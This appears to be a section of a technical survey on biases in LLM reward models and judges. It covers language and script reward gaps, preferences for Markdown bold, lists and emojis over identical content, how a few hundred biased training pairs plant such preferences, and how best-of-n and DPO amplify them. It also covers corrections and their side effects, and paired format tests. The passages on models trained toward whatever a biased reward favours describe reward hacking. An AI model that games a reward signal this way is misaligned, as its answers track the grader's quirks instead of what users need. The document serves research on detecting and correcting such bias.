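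Mixed groups can arise by accident. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a model for English and eight Indian languages. When a group contained answers in both Latin and Indian scripts, the Latin-script answers received 0.168 more reward on average. The rewards came from task graders, not a learned reward model, and the Latin-script answers may have been correct more often, so the result doesn't show that the script caused the higher reward.

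One safeguard is to give wrong-language answers no reward. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki et al., 2026) does this by multiplying the reward by zero. But reward models often give negative scores, and multiplying a negative score by zero raises it. The English response that scored −4.51 would have gained 4.51 points for being in the wrong language. With such a model, wrong-language answers need a fixed reward below the usual range.

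### Standardizing rewards by language

If the shift affects the planned use, a team can standardize the scores in each language:

$$r' = \frac{r-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of scores in language $\ell$. *LexLattice* (2026), which trains a model to summarize documents in several languages, updates both values throughout training.

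Estimating each language's mean and standard deviation from the policy's own responses can erase real differences in quality. Suppose a reward model gives equally good answers the same score in English and Hindi, but the policy's answers average 5 in English and 2 in Hindi because its Hindi is worse. If the standard deviation is 1 in both languages, a Hindi answer that scores 3 becomes 1 after standardization, while an English answer that scores 5 becomes 0. A filter that uses the standardized scores would then rank the weaker Hindi answer higher.

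Parallel texts avoid this problem because their content is the same in every language. Guo and colleagues deliberately mix languages within a group and reward each answer for its similarity in meaning to a reference answer. They found that even accurate translations received different similarity scores depending on the language pair. One of their two corrections averages the scores of 30 translated answers for each language pair, then raises or lowers that pair's scores to offset the difference between its average and the overall average. If translations average 0.70 for one pair and 0.80 overall, an answer in that pair that scores 0.65 is raised to 0.75 at full correction strength.

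Zhou and colleagues tested a similar correction that subtracts each language's offset but leaves the spread unchanged. It reduced the average gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 points. They estimated and tested the offsets on the same responses, so the gap would probably be larger on new ones. But chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of 23 rates, each based on 100 items. This chance gap is about 10 points, according to a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores.

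Dividing scores by each language's standard deviation is harder to justify than subtracting an offset. In the 23-language study, the standard deviation was 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian, so dividing would make a one-point difference count 26% more in Persian than in English. That is appropriate if the model uses a narrower scale for Persian. If the model is instead worse at telling Persian responses apart, dividing would amplify its mistakes.

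Leaving the scores unadjusted is safest when all comparisons are within one language. When languages share a threshold or appear in the same group, the correction least likely to hide real differences in quality is a fixed offset for each language and task, estimated from parallel chosen and rejected responses. This requires identifying each response's language reliably and estimating the offsets again whenever the reward model changes.

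## Testing for formatting preferences

Presenting the same content as a bulleted list with bold headings instead of a paragraph can change its score, just as changing the language can. Chat models write this formatting in Markdown, which puts double asterisks around bold text and a hyphen or number before each list item. A preference for markup can enter training as label bias, if judges or reward models favour it, or as a scoring artifact, if markup changes the number, position or predictability of the scored tokens. The evidence is strong for label bias but indirect for a scoring artifact.

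### What judges favour when the content is the same

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected chat responses that contained a particular format, made a copy of each without it, and had judges compare the two versions. They made 200 pairs per format. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo and three reward models picked the version with the format, counting a tie as half.

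| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

Formatting can also outweigh content. Given two correct solutions to a trigonometry problem, GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous one. After the researchers put parts of the other solution in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one instead.

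Newer judges have the same preference. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five models strongly preferred Markdown to plain prose with identical content, and every judge's preference for Markdown was stronger than its preference for padding. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four picked Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57% and GPT-4o was close to them at 53%. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that strong judges and reward models were still highly susceptible to several of them.

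However, people sometimes like lists as much as reward models do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions in a pair were rewrites, traces of rewriting couldn't explain a preference. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. For list structure, the reward models disagreed on about 13% to 15%, the lowest rate of the five.

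That low figure is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. The models preferred the list 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. Two judges who each pick the list 89.5% of the time, but choose independently on each pair, would disagree on 2 × 0.895 × 0.105, or 18.8%, of pairs. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a shared preference for lists rather than from knowing which answers a list improves.

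The two human results, 57% for Markdown and nearly 90% for lists, are hard to reconcile. The 57% figure comes from only 30 pairs, and the two studies changed different things. Whether the annotators saw bold text or raw asterisks would also matter.

### A few hundred pairs can bias a reward model

Zhang and colleagues also measured how little biased data it takes to create such a preference. They tested bold and lists in separate runs. For each, they started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and deleted every pair that contained the format. They then added pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected one was the same text without it, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B.

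| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Picks bold | Picks list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

A share of 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. So few were probably enough because the filtering had removed all other evidence about the format. In an ordinary dataset, with thousands of lists among both chosen and rejected responses, the same 500 pairs might matter much less. The 57.5% in the first row is weak evidence of a remaining bias towards bold, since its 95% interval runs from about 51% to 64%.

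Selection and training then made the preferred formats more common. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. When the reward model was biased towards bold text and lists, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

The researchers started training from a model that wrote almost no bold text. Offline DPO used one set of the model's own answers, ranked by the reward model. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds, with new answers in each round.

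| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

A reward model can favour bold text only if at least one of the sampled answers contains it. If 0.4% of answers contain bold, a set of five samples will include at least one such answer about 2% of the time. If 4.2% of answers contain bold, this rises to 19%. Each round of iterative DPO therefore gives the reward model more chances to select bold answers, while offline DPO keeps using the first round's answers.

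The added pairs don't explain all of the bolding, though. A publicly released model, trained by iterative DPO from the same starting point but with a different reward model and none of the added pairs, used bold in 41.5% of its answers. The win rates also call for caution, because the length correction doesn't adjust for formatting and GPT-4 was the judge.

### How a mild lean becomes a habit

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, which many open reward models train on. When only one response had a list, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. Some of those lists probably won on content, but suppose the whole lean came from the layout. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% win rate is a reward lead of

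$$\log\frac{0.655}{0.345} = 0.64$$

At the DPO optimum, this lead multiplies the odds of writing a list by $e^{0.64/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is about 600, so a model that used lists in 20% of its answers would use them in more than 99%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the factor is 3.6, and the model would use lists in 47% of its answers.

Real training stops short of this optimum, but the calculation shows that a mild preference in the labels can produce lists in almost every response, even when the program counts tokens correctly. A reward model that favored lists by the same margin would have the same effect in reinforcement learning at the same beta.

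### Why the opening tokens matter

Another experiment supports the D2PO finding that DPO changes early tokens most. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama 3 model trained by iterative DPO with its starting model, token by token. The KL divergence between the two was high at the first positions and then fell substantially. These appear to be the same public models that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, where the share of answers containing bold text rose from 0.4% to 41.5%. Neither team checked how much of the early divergence came from formatting, and changes in tone or in the decision to refuse could also explain it.

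In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on full and truncated responses. The length-controlled win rate was 24.90% with full responses, 25.19% with only the first half of each response and 21.13% with only the first quarter. The model scored 21.45% before DPO. They also generated answers by sampling the opening from the DPO model and the rest from the original model. For the same total KL divergence, these answers earned more reward than answers sampled from a blend of the two models throughout.

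The first few tokens can determine an answer's layout because each token depends on the ones before it. Once an answer has one bullet, a second almost always follows. As described earlier, a model's predictions are also less certain at the start of an answer, so training can change those tokens more easily.

The DPO gradient shows when this produces a preference. Take a point where a list and a prose answer still share the same text, and let $p$ be the probability of the token that starts the list. If the list is the chosen response, the first update pushes that token's logit by

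$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big[(1-p)-(-p)\big]=\frac{\beta}{2}$$

The first term comes from raising the list's probability and the second from lowering the prose's. If the prose is chosen, the push is $-\beta/2$. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the pushes cancel for any value of $p$. So at the first update, balanced labels don't change this choice, while labels that favour lists shift it towards lists.

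### One answer as prose and as a list

Suppose someone asks what to take on a walk. The prose answer is "You should bring water, food, and a map." The list version has "You should bring", a colon and a blank line, then three bullets for water, food and a map. Llama 3's tokenizer splits the prose into 11 tokens and the list into 13, because the list adds six tokens of markup and line breaks but drops two commas, the "and" and the full stop. GPT-2's tokenizer also produces 11 tokens for the prose, but 15 for the list, because it splits the colon and the two line breaks into three tokens where Llama 3's uses one. Bold markers around the items would add at least four more tokens with either tokenizer.

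With the end token, the Llama 3 counts are 12 and 14. The table gives the scores, before multiplying by beta, under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Prose sum | List sum | Prose average | List average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token's log-ratio is 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Training makes the list opening three times as likely | −0.69 | 1.10 | −0.058 | 0.078 |
| Plain log-probabilities, with two extra near-certain tokens in the list | −12.00 | −12.04 | −1.00 | −0.86 |

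In the first row, the extra tokens give the list a lead of 0.02, which is only 0.002 after multiplying by a beta of 0.1.

In the second row, training raises the probability of the colon and line breaks after "bring" from 0.2 to 0.6. The remaining probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which halves the chance of continuing in prose. All other log-ratios stay at zero. This one decision gives the list a lead of 1.79. Multiplied by beta, the lead is 0.18, which is 90 times the effect of the extra tokens. Averaging with beta rescaled to 1.3 gives almost the same lead, so dividing by length doesn't remove a preference that comes from the opening.

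The third row applies to methods without a reference model, such as SimPO. Markup is easy to predict, so it raises the average log-probability. With SimPO's beta of 2, the list's score starts 0.28 higher than the prose's, whereas in DPO the two scores start equal. With gamma at 1, a pair has a weight of 0.67 in the SimPO update if the list is chosen and 0.78 if the prose is chosen. The list's higher score therefore makes training push slightly harder towards prose.

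No experiment described here isolates the effect of sequence scoring on formatting preferences. A direct test would use pairs with identical content in two layouts and assign the labels at random, so that each layout is preferred half the time. Any consistent shift toward one layout would then come from the scoring or the optimizer. Repeating the run with summed scores, with averaged scores, and with the markup tokens masked would show which choice matters.

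### Corrections and their side effects

The simplest correction is to delete every response that contains a format, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment this removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on the hardest chat comparisons from 71.4% to 64.4%. They got better results from a reward model with two outputs, one trained to correlate with the amount of formatting and the other trained not to. This reduced the preference for bold from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, without lowering accuracy on those comparisons.

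Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs. Where neither response had a feature, they rewrote the rejected one to include it, which trained the reward models against that feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did, so there was little to correct, and in the new pairs lists appeared only in rejected responses.

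*SteerRM* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features in a reward model's early layers that respond to double asterisks. Similar features appear in different reward models, so a team can suppress them without retraining. However, the method can't distinguish useful bold text from decoration.

Removing one preference may also strengthen another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Their main example is the length penalty described earlier, which made a model's answers shorter but less accurate and more confident.

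Their re-test of a published length correction on five reward models also included a second correction. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt, with and without a correction. The first correction estimates how the reward changes with length and subtracts that trend. The second comes from *One Bias After Another* and changes the reward model's internal representation $h$. It takes the average difference between the representations of long and short answers, scales it to length one, and removes that direction $p$:

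$$h' = h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

The table gives the correlation between length and reward within each prompt. It also gives the length-controlled win rate of the corrected picks against the uncorrected ones, where 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Trend subtracted | Direction removed | Win rate, trend | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
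| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Removing the direction brought every correlation closer to zero and improved the answers selected by four reward models, but it gave the worst result of all for the AllenAI model. This shows that a length correction can fail. It doesn't show whether selection shifted toward formatting, because the researchers didn't measure whether the selected answers had more lists or bold text.

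Their theory suggests what to look for. In a simplified model where the reward is a sum of normally distributed features, each with weight one, removing length from the reward changes the average of another feature $j$ by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length},\,j)}{\beta}$$

The covariance is measured on the reference model's answers. Correcting for length will also reduce bullets if the model's longer answers have more of them, but will increase bullets if the model uses them mainly to be brief. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish these cases, because the covariance depends on the model that writes the answers. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough information to rule out this kind of side effect.

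The closest evidence about formatting is in the first table of this section. OffsetBias is FsfairX with further training against several other biases. Its preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%.

### A paired format test

A team can test its own judge or reward model with a few hundred prompts from real use, each paired with two answers that differ in only one formatting feature. A script can strip bold markers or emojis without touching the words, but turning prose into a list takes rewriting. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives a usable instruction for having a model lay out a maths solution like a textbook while keeping the same steps and final answer, including any errors. The instruction also requires explicit step labels, which may help a reader follow the argument. Rewriting in both directions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues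 did, and having a person compare the facts in the two answers reduces such unintended differences.

The measurements are simple. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and double asterisks. Recording these and the token counts for both versions shows whether a format change also changed the length. Judges that compare two answers should see each pair in both orders. With 200 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

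People should judge a sample of the same pairs, displayed as users will see them. The rate at which they choose the formatted response is a better target for the judge than 50%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as unbiased. A 50% target is right only if the format makes no difference to readers. The team running the test should also count how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on individual pairs.

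For a model trained with DPO, the test should compute the implicit reward three times: over all tokens, without the markup tokens, and without the first few tokens after the two versions diverge. If the preference disappears in the second calculation, it comes from the markup tokens. If it disappears only in the third, it comes from those first few tokens. Zhang and colleagues ran only the first calculation, on the DPO model Zephyr, which picked bold text in 37.5% of pairs. We can't tell from that figure whether the labels or the extra asterisks were responsible.

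Style-controlled benchmarks test whether a format preference overrides quality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, which has three versions of every response: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons. A comparison is easy when the better answer has the more elaborate style and hard when the worse answer does. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a similar test from real votes, keeping pairs where people rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that always picked the short, plain answer would get every item right, so the test needs a companion set in which the elaborate answer is better.

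After training, developers should report the share of answers with lists, bold text, headings, emojis and links for each type of prompt, both for ordinary answers and for best-of-n picks. They should run the same check on any length correction, even one not meant to affect formatting.

### When formatting helps the reader

Numbered steps help someone following a recipe or installing software, and headings help in a long reference answer. A list is worse for an argument in which each point depends on the last, because it drops the connecting words. The walk example lost only an "and", but a paragraph of reasoning may lose its "because" and "unless". Whether lists should be rewarded therefore depends on the prompt.

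Whether emojis and links are appropriate depends even more on the request. One of Zhang and colleagues' example prompts asks for a social media profile in a casual tone, where the user may want an emoji. A link is partly content, since it lets a reader check a claim, so removing it changes the substance of the answer. It deserves credit only if it works and supports the claim, which a reward model that reads only text can't verify.

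A correction should therefore target only the types of task where the judge's format preferences differ from people's. In practice, that means adding pairs that favor lists for instructions and comparisons, and prose for explanations. If users get answers through a medium that doesn't display Markdown, such as text messages or a voice assistant, the human judgments have to come from that setting too.
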